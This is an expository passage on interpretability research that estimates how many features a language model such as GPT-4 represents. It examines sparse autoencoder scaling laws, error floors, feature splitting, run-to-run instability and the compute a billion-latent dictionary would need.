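Another approach is to estimate how many latents a dictionary would need to rebuild a model's activation vectors accurately. OpenAI published data for such an estimate in June 2024. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing size on GPT-4 and found that the error fell along a smooth curve. The curve can be extended to a billion latents, but the result depends heavily on a constant in its formula that nobody has fully explained.

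### Running GPT-4 on rebuilt vectors

The largest dictionary was trained on 40 billion tokens. Of its 16 million latents, 7% were dead, which left about 15 million live ones, slightly more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary. Gao and colleagues credited two measures with limiting dead latents. They initialized each latent's row of E to point in the same direction as its column of D, and they added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the others had missed.

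A latent can be alive without having a single clear meaning. When the researchers looked at random activations of the latents, they judged that a large fraction, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have one. They thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might fix this.

To measure how much the dictionary had captured, OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt vectors in place of the originals at that one layer and tested how well it predicted text. Earlier studies had reported this kind of result as a percentage, with 0% for a model whose vectors are all replaced by zeros. OpenAI's dictionary scores 98.2% on that scale, but zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor dictionary scores high. The researchers instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicts text equally well, which came to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

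The two figures describe the same result. Language models improve slowly with compute, so a small loss of accuracy is equivalent to a large cut in compute. The 10% depends on how much the missing information matters for prediction, and a few common features could matter more than millions of rare ones. It therefore doesn't show that the dictionary found 10% of GPT-4's features, or that the full number is about 150 million.

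The result may also understate the dictionary's error, because the activation vectors came from passages of only 64 tokens. The researchers found that tokens later in a passage were harder to rebuild, perhaps because their vectors hold more features. The errors would probably be larger on long documents.

### The fitted law

Gao and colleagues reported the average squared error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average vector. An error of 1 means that the dictionary is no better than this guess, and 0 means a perfect copy. They fitted this formula for a dictionary with n latents, k of them active per token:

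L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

| Coefficient | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.50 | Sets the overall size of the first term |
| β_k | 0.26 | Raises the first term as k grows |
| β_n | −0.017 | Lowers the first term as n grows |
| γ | −0.042 | Makes the first term fall faster with n when k is larger |
| ζ | −1.32 | Sets the overall size of the second term |
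| η | −0.085 | Lowers the second term slightly as k grows |

The same formula is easier to read with the exponentials worked out:

L ≈ 0.61 × k^0.26 × n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 × k^−0.085

The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. In practice, a larger k always improves the copy. The positive β_k alone would make the copy worse as k grows, but the γ term outweighs it in any dictionary with more than about 500 latents. The second term is the irreducible error, or floor. It does not depend on n, so according to the formula no number of latents can remove it.

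With 32 active latents, the formula becomes

L ≈ 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20

Doubling the number of latents cuts the reducible error by about 11%, and halving that error takes about 70 times as many latents. The table extends the formula to a billion latents and beyond. The last two rows are extrapolations far outside the range OpenAI tested.

| Latents | Reducible error, k = 32 | Floor, k = 32 | Total, k = 32 | Total, k = 128 |
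|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Even the row for 16 million is a prediction. The formula describes dictionaries trained until their error almost stopped falling, which takes more tokens as n grows. OpenAI lacked the compute to train the largest dictionary that long and left it out of the consistent series. Its actual error was presumably somewhat higher than the formula gives.

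Going from 16 million latents to a billion would reduce the error by only a sixth, from 0.30 to 0.25. Allowing 128 active latents instead of 32 would reduce it more, without adding any latents to the dictionary. But the formula breaks down as the number of active latents, k, approaches the model's width, because reconstructing the activations then becomes trivial.

The formula gives the number of latents needed to reach any error above the floor. At k = 32, an error of 0.25 takes about a billion latents and 0.22 takes about 250 billion. An error of 0.19 is below the floor, so no number of latents would reach it. The number needed therefore depends on the target error, and no particular error corresponds to having found all the features.

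### Why the curve gives no feature count

The error curve could flatten once the dictionary has a latent for every feature, but the earlier part of the curve would not show that this was about to happen.

The reason is clearest in the simplified setting of Michaud and colleagues, where n latents cover the n most common features. If the frequency of features falls as a power of their rank, the error from the features that are still missing also follows a power law. For an endless list of features, the missing error is

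A × n^−a

For a list that stops after M features, it is smaller by the share that would have come from the features beyond M:

A × n^−a − A × M^−a

The amount subtracted does not depend on n, so while n is below M it only lowers the fitted constant. A finite list and an infinite one therefore produce curves of the same shape.

If GPT-4 had exactly a billion features at this layer, the error at k = 32 would follow the fitted curve down to 0.25 and then stop falling, although the fit to smaller dictionaries gives a floor of 0.20. With a trillion features, the error would stop falling at about 0.22. Dictionaries of up to 16 million latents would give identical results in both cases.

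The slope of the curve gives inconsistent estimates of the number of features. In the same simplified setting, an error that falls as n^−0.163 means that feature frequencies fall with an exponent of 1.163. With 15 trillion training tokens and 1,000 mentions per feature, the earlier tail calculation then gives about 570 million features. But at k = 128 the slope is 0.221, which gives about 220 million. The frequencies of GPT-4's features can't depend on the k chosen for the dictionary, so the slope must reflect something else as well. Michaud and colleagues point out that an equally smooth curve could arise if the extra latents only covered common, curved features more finely.

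Wider dictionaries also reduce error when there is no structure to find. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32 active latents on lists of 768 random numbers, which contain no features. The error still fell in proportion to n^−0.04 as the number of latents, n, grew. For GPT-2 Small, whose vectors are about the same length, the exponent was about −0.26. A dictionary with infinitely many latents, one in every possible direction, could rebuild any vector perfectly with one active latent, but the researchers called such a dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

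A larger dictionary reduces error partly in the way a longer code would. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 650 bits with 16 million latents and about 840 with a billion, so the larger dictionary can describe each vector in more detail whether or not its latents correspond to anything in the model. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warned that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair.

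Even perfect reconstruction does not determine which features are present. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simplest possible data, in which every vector is a multiple of a single direction v. Two latents, one pointing along v and one pointing the opposite way, can reconstruct this data. But a dictionary can also use pairs of latents that lean away from v on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel when both are active. They can lean at any angle below 90° and in any sideways direction, so infinitely many dictionaries have zero error. Two of these dictionaries can have latents almost perpendicular to each other's. A researcher who examined the latents one by one could reach a different conclusion about the data from each dictionary.

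There is some evidence that larger dictionaries do better because they capture more real features. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a review, and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. In GPT-2 Small, scores generally improved with dictionary size. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, latents that matched the tasks only began to develop after about 10 billion tokens of training. But most of these tasks concern fairly common properties, so the results are weak evidence about the rare features that make up most of any estimate in the billions.

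### Larger models have worse curves

OpenAI also trained dictionaries on smaller models with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4. With 32 active latents, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

If that trend continued, a model larger than GPT-4 would need more than a billion latents to reach an error of 0.25. Gao and colleagues did not include model size in their formula, so it can't be used to estimate how many more.

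In later measurements on other models, a dictionary of a fixed size also usually had a higher error on the larger model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) trained dictionaries with 8,192 latents on vectors for captioned photographs from the COCO collection. With 32 active latents, the error was 0.277 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 0.280 for the 4-billion version. For two sizes of an embedding model called F2LLM, it was 0.263 and 0.304. The larger model had the higher error in six of the seven pairs in that test. The exception was an image model, and the differences in most other pairs were small.

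A larger model can have a higher error without having more features. Larger models usually have wider vectors and may have more features active on each token, so 32 latents may capture a smaller share of what is there. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared three sizes of DINOv3, an image model, all trained to imitate the same larger model. The larger versions had higher reconstruction error, but their dictionaries matched known concepts better. The paper conjectures that all three versions had learned the same set of concepts. If so, the error rose with model size while the number of features stayed the same. However, the errors were not adjusted for the scale of each model's vectors, which weakens the comparison.

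### What the floor consists of

At 16 million latents and k = 32, two thirds of the predicted error is the floor, the part that would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, since a large enough dictionary can in principle reproduce any input. They added a constant term for it because the formula fitted substantially worse without one, and they said they did not fully understand why.

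Their hypothesis was that activation vectors contain a range of components, from highly structured ones to something like random noise. The error curve for noise is so shallow that a fit could easily give a constant instead. If the whole floor of 0.20 fell as n^−0.04, as in the experiment with random numbers, it would be about 0.17 at a billion latents. The total error would then be 0.22 instead of 0.25, and would keep falling very slowly indefinitely.

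Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector itself, which is the original vector minus the copy. They use "dark matter" to mean everything a dictionary fails to rebuild, whereas Olah had used it for features too rare to find. They took published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and a sample of about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted the matrix that best predicted the error vector from the original vector on part of the sample, then tested it on the rest.

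Using a matrix to predict a dictionary's error from the original vector is a way to separate missing features from other errors. If the dictionary lacks a latent for some feature, the feature's direction appears in full in both the original vector and the error, so a matrix can predict that part of the error. The dictionary's mistakes on features it has learned come from a non-linear step, choosing which latents are active, so a matrix should be much worse at predicting them.

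The matrix explained 15% to 72% of the error, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. Engels and colleagues called this part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The size of the error was even easier to predict than its direction, with 70% to 95% of the variation in size explained. Large dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, at a fixed sparsity, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the total error has three parts:

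- features that do not have a latent yet
- mistakes that the dictionary makes in rebuilding the features it has learned
- dense content, meaning anything in the vector that isn't a sparse sum of features

Only the first part, the error from missing features, shrinks as latents are added, so the other two would make up the floor. If this applies to GPT-4, missing features account for about 0.10 of the 0.30 error at 16 million latents and k = 32, and the remaining 0.20 can't be used to estimate how many features are missing.

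The researchers tested the method on data with a known answer. They treated a dictionary's output as an original vector, since they knew exactly which latents it was made of, and added random noise to imitate dense content or the dictionary's mistakes. The method's estimates of dense content and of mistakes correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on artificial vectors made from 100,000 random directions, so it relies on some property of real latents that nobody has identified.

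Other tests found that the two kinds of error differ only slightly. Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each kind. The one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. Since a dictionary could still explain 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, that error isn't pure noise and may well include some features.

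The nonlinear part of the error was also hard to remove. A stronger encoder, which searched for a better combination of the existing latents, cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Dictionaries from earlier parts of the model could predict 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part.

The constant nonlinear error may be specific to middle layers. At layers nearer the start and end of the Gemma models, it fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, although there were too few dictionaries to be sure. OpenAI took its vectors five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, so Gemma's later layers may be the better comparison.

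Later work supports the idea that linear error consists partly of missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B only on clinical text. They left less error on such text than general-purpose dictionaries did, and a smaller share of that error was linear. Training on one subject apparently let them learn features that the general dictionaries had missed.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested whether OpenAI's formula holds at other layers by fitting it to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The error fell fastest with dictionary size about five-sixths of the way through the models, where the exponent at k = 50 was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.18. Extra latents helped less in the middle layers. Anthropic's Sonnet dictionaries came from a middle layer, so a curve like GPT-4's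 would probably overstate how much extra latents reduce their error.

Most layers had dictionaries of only two sizes, which isn't enough to estimate a floor. Zaher and colleagues could estimate one at six layers, three in each model. In both models, the floors were higher at layers where the activation vectors lie on more strongly curved surfaces and vary in more independent ways. The layers would fall in this order in both models by chance one time in 36, so this is modest evidence, and the researchers called it suggestive.

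They got better evidence by training dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents on 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space. The dictionaries rebuilt flat surfaces almost perfectly. On curved ones, the error left at the largest dictionary size depended mainly on how curved the surface was. A few active latents can only add up to a flat patch, which doesn't quite fit a curved surface. This could explain part of the GPT-4 floor without noise or missing features.

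But more latents mean smaller patches, which fit better, so Shi and colleagues conclude in their survey that curvature alone doesn't prove that any error would remain in an infinitely large dictionary. Zaher and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They describe an error that shrinks only slowly as latents are added, over the range of sizes that anyone can train.

The floor's height is also uncertain. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted an extended version of OpenAI's formula to dictionaries with 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. The fit explained 97.8% of the variation, but at k = 32 its coefficients give a floor of about 0.08, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4. Some of that gap may come from real differences between the vectors in the two studies. But three sizes that span only a fourfold range are a weak basis for estimating where a curve levels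 off. OpenAI's fit has the same problem on a larger scale, since a billion latents is about 60 times the size of its largest dictionary.

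## Whether more latents mean more features

Every extrapolation from dictionaries assumes that extra latents mostly represent features that smaller dictionaries missed. If extra latents mostly split features that smaller dictionaries already had, a billion latents could correspond to far fewer than a billion features.

The larger Sonnet dictionaries split existing latents and also include new features. One San Francisco latent in the 1M dictionary becomes two in the 4M and eleven in the 34M. The finer latents are close to the original in direction, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. The 4M and 34M dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents in the same neighbourhood. Templeton and colleagues found no counterpart in the 1M dictionary, where none of the nearest latents seemed related.

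The San Francisco example is worrying because the number of alive latents also grew 11-fold between the smallest and largest dictionaries. If every latent in the 1M dictionary had split the way San Francisco did, splitting would account for nearly all of the 12 million alive latents. The earthquake latents show that splitting can't account for all of them, but two examples aren't enough to tell whether split latents or new ones are more common.

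### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (SAEs are sparse autoencoders), Bussmann and Leask measured what share of a larger dictionary's latents are new. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. To compare two latents, they took the dot product of their decoder columns, each scaled to length 1. They counted a latent in the larger dictionary as a version of an old one if it scored above 0.7 with any latent in the smaller dictionary, and as new otherwise.

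By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary were new compared with the one half its size. One of them responds to "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary responds to words like "suggest" and "note", and scored only 0.35.

The researchers then added each latent to the smaller dictionary, one at a time, and measured how well the dictionary rebuilt activation vectors. A latent with new information should reduce the error, while a duplicate should increase it because the same information is then added twice.

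| Latents in the larger dictionary | Number | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Versions of old latents | 879 | 281 | 598 |

The rule works well for the new latents but less well for the others, since about a third of those also added something. Adding all 657 new latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the new latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

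Bussmann and Leask also built a combined dictionary. They started with the 768 latents of the smallest one and went through the larger ones in order, adding only latents that were new compared with everything collected so far. From the sizes they report, one can work out what share of the latents was new at each stage:

| Dictionaries added | Latents in them | New latents | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|
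| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% |
| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | 29,729 | 40% |

The share of latents that no smaller dictionary had hardly fell as the dictionaries grew 32-fold. (Bussmann and Leask give about 35% in their summary.) If it stayed at 40%, a dictionary with a billion latents would have about 400 million new ones. That is a long extrapolation from GPT-2 Small, since a billion is about 20,000 times the size of the largest dictionary in the table.

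The answer also depends on the threshold of 0.7, which the researchers called somewhat arbitrary. When they and others applied the method to two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, they had to lower it to 0.4. A latent can also count as new when it only combines old ones. A latent that combines two perpendicular features in equal parts scores 0.71 with each, just enough to count as old, but one that combines three scores 0.58 with each and counts as new. The one-at-a-time test would catch most of these combinations, because adding one to a dictionary that already has its parts should increase the error. However, the detailed counts from that test cover only the smallest pair of dictionaries.

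### Latents that combine other latents

A larger dictionary may learn latents that combine features, because the training objective favours having fewer latents active per input. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that each input activates one latent instead of two.

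Some dictionaries are trained with a penalty of λ times the sum of their scores. If blue and square are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them rebuilds the vector just as well with a score of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. With enough latents available, training therefore favours a latent for each combination. For 100 colours and 100 shapes, that would mean 10,000 latents for 200 features.

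To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues took a dictionary of 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small and trained a second dictionary, with 2,304 latents, on its decoder columns. The second dictionary used about four latents, on average, to rebuild each column. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that responded to scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the parts and asked which of five latents they came from, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

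The parts also closely resembled latents in ordinary dictionaries of about the same size. This suggests that many latents in the large dictionary are combinations of latents a smaller dictionary already has.

The experiment shows that a latent with a clear, specific meaning isn't necessarily a basic unit. But the second dictionary explained only 55% of the variation in the columns, and the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein, so GPT-2 may still have a feature for him.

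Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They concluded that no single dictionary size gives such a set, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones contain combinations of features. They suggested choosing the size that suits the task. In their own tests of usefulness, they didn't find a best size either. On eight datasets, the accuracy of the single most predictive latent rose with dictionary size for some tasks but not for others, whereas Gao and colleagues found a general improvement on their 61 tasks.

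They studied only two models and no dictionaries close to the size of Sonnet's, and said they were uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their results are evidence against using the number of latents as the number of features, but a true number could still exist.

### When latents tile a curve

Splitting could become much worse in large dictionaries if features have continuous shapes, as the days of the week seem to. Michaud and colleagues, whose simple case of present-or-absent features gave the rule of one latent per feature, also worked out what happens for features spread along a curve or surface, which they call feature manifolds. They made four assumptions:

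- Each latent is active only when one particular feature is present.
- Different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space, so the errors on them simply add up.
- The r-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to r^−(1+α).
- If a feature has n latents, the loss on it is proportional to n^−β.

A larger β means that a few latents soon deal with most of a feature. Training should then distribute the latents so that one more would reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it went. The benefit of another latent for feature r is its frequency times β × n^−(1+β). Setting this equal for all features gives the number of latents for each one:

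n_r ∝ r^−(1+α)/(1+β)

What happens next depends on which exponent is larger. If α is smaller than β, the number of latents falls slowly down the list, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, it falls so quickly that the most common features keep a fixed share of all latents, however many there are. For a dictionary with N latents, the number of features found then grows only as

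N^((1+β)/(1+α))

so the number of features per latent shrinks towards zero. This is the bad regime, in which new latents go mostly to common curves.

Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial data and measured a β of about 0.05 for points on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. They estimated α from how language models improve with size, getting 0.07 and 0.34. Both are larger than β, which would put dictionaries in the bad regime, but the effect would be moderate. By the formula, going from 12 million latents to a billion would multiply the number of features found by about 78 if α is 0.07 and about 33 if α is 0.34, instead of 85.

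The result could be much worse if only a few common features are curved, as in the simulation where 100 million latents found 3 million features. It could also be better because real features vary in strength as well as position. In the experiments where the distance from the centre varied, a feature used only about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along it, so a circle would need only about four. They considered this probably the strongest argument against the bad regime.

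They also looked for direct signs of tiling in Gemma Scope. If many latents covered one low-dimensional curve, neighbouring latents would point in almost the same direction. They found few such pairs in most dictionaries. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were all dead.

This makes dense tiling of simple curves unlikely in those dictionaries, but it is weaker evidence against milder cases. Evenly spaced latents on a circle have a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their neighbours only when there are at least 26 of them, and seven latents for the days of the week would reach just 0.62. The researchers did not claim to know which regime real dictionaries are in, and described the paper as mainly a way of framing the question.

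### Two runs, two sets of latents

If dictionaries found the features that a model really has, two training runs on the same data should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained dictionaries from different random starting values on the same activation vectors in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair the latents of two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder rows and once by decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarity scores were at least 0.7.

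Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active per token, but it rose with longer training. An early version of the paper concluded that dictionaries "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

The latents found in only one run were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given a description of this latent scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting which passages would activate it, but the other run had no similar latent.

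Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement. When they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents scored above 0.7 with a latent in the other dictionary. Most of the difference probably comes from the type of dictionary. Leask and colleagues used a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, as Anthropic did, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU dictionaries agreed more across runs.

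In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Type of dictionary | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
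|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

So the Sonnet dictionaries may be more reproducible than GPT-4's, though nobody has published a comparison at that size. The greater stability also comes with less accurate reconstruction of the activation vectors.

More training did not remove the unstable latents. Their share in the main TopK setup levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. They were more often about the surface form of the text than stable latents were. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

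Gerasimov and colleagues also explain how a latent can fail to reappear in another run without being noise. The individual directions of the unstable latents differed between runs, but as a group they covered much the same part of activation space. The same thing happened with artificial data in which 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane and 80 others did not. Different runs almost always found the same directions for the 80, but they divided the plane differently, so latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

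### Estimating a total from the overlap

Ecologists use overlap between samples to estimate the size of a population that they can't count directly. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second sample. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the method, known as capture-recapture, and its simplest formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

total ≈ (first sample × second sample) / animals in both

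In a capture-recapture study, finding few tagged animals in the second sample indicates a large population. Two dictionaries could serve as the two samples, but nobody appears to have published such an estimate for a language model.

Estimating the total number of features from the overlap between two dictionaries gives figures that are not credible, because the formula assumes that every feature has the same chance of getting a latent. For Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents with 42% in common give a total of about 78,000. For Llama 3 8B, the same calculation gives about 440,000. If the assumption were true for Pythia, a latent from one run would have a 0.58⁸, or about 1%, chance of being missing from eight others, but about 35% were missing. Nine dictionaries with 35% unique latents contain about 103,000 latents that appear only once, which is more than the estimated total of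 78,000.

The GPT-2 dictionaries show the opposite problem. The two runs share 94% of their latents, so the formula gives a total about 6% larger than the dictionary, whatever the dictionary's size. The runs agree because they learn the same common features, and their overlap gives no information about rarer features that neither run had room for.

A method by the statistician Anne Chao allows for unequal chances of being seen by using the number of items seen exactly once and exactly twice. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies it to changes in prompts, notes that it gives a lower bound on the total. That bound would be useful only if the items are features. Paulo and Belrose found that the number of latents unique to one run fell towards a level above zero as they added runs. If that level is real, each new run adds new latents and the total has no limit.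 We would expect this if some latents are arbitrary directions in a shared plane, which contains infinitely many.

Gerasimov and colleagues merged latents from many runs and removed near-duplicates. The resulting pool is the closest thing to a combined count, but they used it to build more stable dictionaries, not to estimate how many features GPT-2 has.

### Whether the finer distinctions are real

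None of this proves that finer latents are artefacts. In the discussion below their post, Bussmann and Leask reported that a single weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary had split into separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-latent one. The original was close to the average of the new ones. A model that can answer questions about dates has to distinguish Monday from Tuesday, so seven is a reasonable count for the days of the week, even if they lie on one circle. Eleven could likewise be a reasonable count for San Francisco.

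Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this view in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. In dictionaries with 8,192 latents for Pythia-70M, latents with many close neighbours were more likely to reappear in another run. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region could be cut up in many ways. Crowding predicted whether a latent would reappear with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. How often the latent was active scored only 0.61.

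The matches seem to be genuine. Stable latents and their counterparts were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation. If training divided crowded regions arbitrarily, latents from different runs should not match this well. But these dictionaries are about 1,400 times smaller than the alive part of Sonnet's largest dictionary, and the result depended on sparsity. The share of stable latents fell from 64% with 64 active latents to 3% with 256, which is hardly sparse for a model of width 512.

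A commenter on the stitching post proposed separating the two views by checking whether the latents that replace a broader one occur together. Latents that usually do are probably axes of one shared space, like red, green and blue, while those that rarely do are alternatives. This test would not settle the matter for a curve, because short arcs of a circle are also alternatives, even when the boundaries between them have no significance in the model.

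A stronger test would change the activation vectors. Researchers could take a passage where one of the eleven San Francisco latents is active, replace that latent's contribution with a neighbouring latent's, and measure how the model's predictions change. They would compare this with the effect of an equally large change that stays within the first latent's range. If the boundary between the latents is real, crossing it should change the predictions more, and in a way that fits the second latent's meaning. The boundary should also fall in the same place when researchers retrain the dictionary. If the latents only tile a smooth surface, the effect should depend on the distance moved, whether or not the change crosses a boundary.

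Gerasimov and colleagues ran a cruder test of this kind. They removed groups of stable and unstable latents and ran GPT-2 on the rebuilt vectors. Removing the stable latents damaged the model's predictions much more, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, since the unstable ones are active less often. This is good evidence that GPT-2 makes more use of what the stable latents capture, but the researchers did not compare split latents with the broader ones they came from.

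## The compute bill for a billion-latent dictionary

When Anthropic announced the Sonnet dictionaries in May 2024, it wrote that finding a full set of features with its current techniques would be "cost-prohibitive" because the computation would "vastly exceed" the compute used to train the model. In the accompanying paper, Templeton and colleagues wrote more mildly that covering every layer would take "much more compute" than training had. Neither text gives a figure.

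The claim is still testable, because the compute needed to train a dictionary depends only on the FLOP per token, the number of training tokens and the number of layers. The calculations here assume that a frontier model has a width of 10,000, which is a guess. The compute is proportional to this width.

### FLOP per token

The encoder and the decoder each have n × d parameters, where n is the number of latents and d the width. Multiplying a vector by either one takes n × d multiplications and about as many additions, or 2nd FLOP. For each training token, a straightforward implementation does six calculations of this size:

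1. Compute the n scores with the encoder.
2. Rebuild the vector with the decoder.
3. Work out how the error would change with each entry of the decoder.
4. Do the same for each latent's score.
5. Do the same for each entry of the encoder.
6. Do the same for the offset b.

Training a dictionary with n latents and width d takes 12 × n × d FLOP per token, or six for each of its 2 × n × d parameters. The usual rule of thumb for language models is also about six FLOP per parameter per training token. With a billion latents and a width of 10,000, the dictionary needs 120 trillion FLOP per token.

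Most of that work has no effect, because nearly all latents are inactive on any one token. The first calculation still has to cover every latent, but the other five only need the active ones. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the rest, and put the saving at up to sixfold. This leaves about 2 × n × d FLOP per token, or 20 trillion for a billion latents. In practice, they found that calculating the encoder's scores took up much of the compute. Their extra loss term for reviving dead latents added about 10%.

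A timing from Google provides a check on the larger figure. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary of 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds, running at 50.8% of their maximum speed. The paper does not specify the width. If the dictionary was for Gemma 2 9B, whose width is 3,584, the formula 12nd gives 23 trillion FLOP for the batch. Google lists a maximum of 123 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, so doing that work in 45 milliseconds would take 52% of the eight chips' maximum speed. The close match suggests that the formula describes what the chips were doing and that Google was not skipping inactive latents.

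### How many tokens

The number of tokens a billion-latent dictionary would need is much less clear. The largest dictionary with a published token count is OpenAI's, which has 16.8 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. A billion latents is about 60 times as many, and there are two rules for scaling up the tokens.

Gao and colleagues measured how many training tokens a dictionary needed before its error almost stopped falling. That number grew roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 Small, where n is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, increasing n 60-fold would multiply the tokens needed by about 14, to 570 billion.

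Templeton and colleagues instead assume that the data must grow in proportion to n, the number of latents. Under this rule, a billion latents would take about 2.4 trillion tokens.

Gao and colleagues noted that the first rule "must break at some point", because each latent would be active on fewer training tokens as the dictionary grew. This might not matter yet at a billion latents. Assuming 32 active latents per token, the average latent in the GPT-4 dictionary was active about 76,000 times during training. In a billion-latent dictionary trained on 570 billion tokens, the average would be about 18,000.

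The average is a poor guide to the rarest latents, though. A concept that occurs once in 16.8 million tokens came up about 2,400 times in OpenAI's 40 billion tokens. A billion-latent dictionary would be meant to capture concepts that occur once in a billion tokens, and each of those would come up only about 570 times in 570 billion tokens. Nobody has published how many mentions a dictionary needs, so it isn't clear whether 570 would be enough.

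Experience so far supports something between the two rules. Templeton and colleagues found that as the compute budget grows, the optimal number of latents grows somewhat faster than the optimal number of training steps. That implies data should grow less than proportionally with latents, although they warned that the trend might change with larger budgets. The number of tokens per latent has also varied widely. In an informal update from April 2024, Anthropic reported training dictionaries on very small models for 200,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each.

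| Dictionary | Latents | Training tokens | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, smallest | 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| Gemma Scope, middle size | 131,072 | 8 billion | 61,000 |
| Gemma Scope, largest | 1 million | 16 billion | 15,000 |
| Anthropic, small models | 131,072 | 0.8 billion | 6,300 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 16.8 million | 40 billion | 2,400 |

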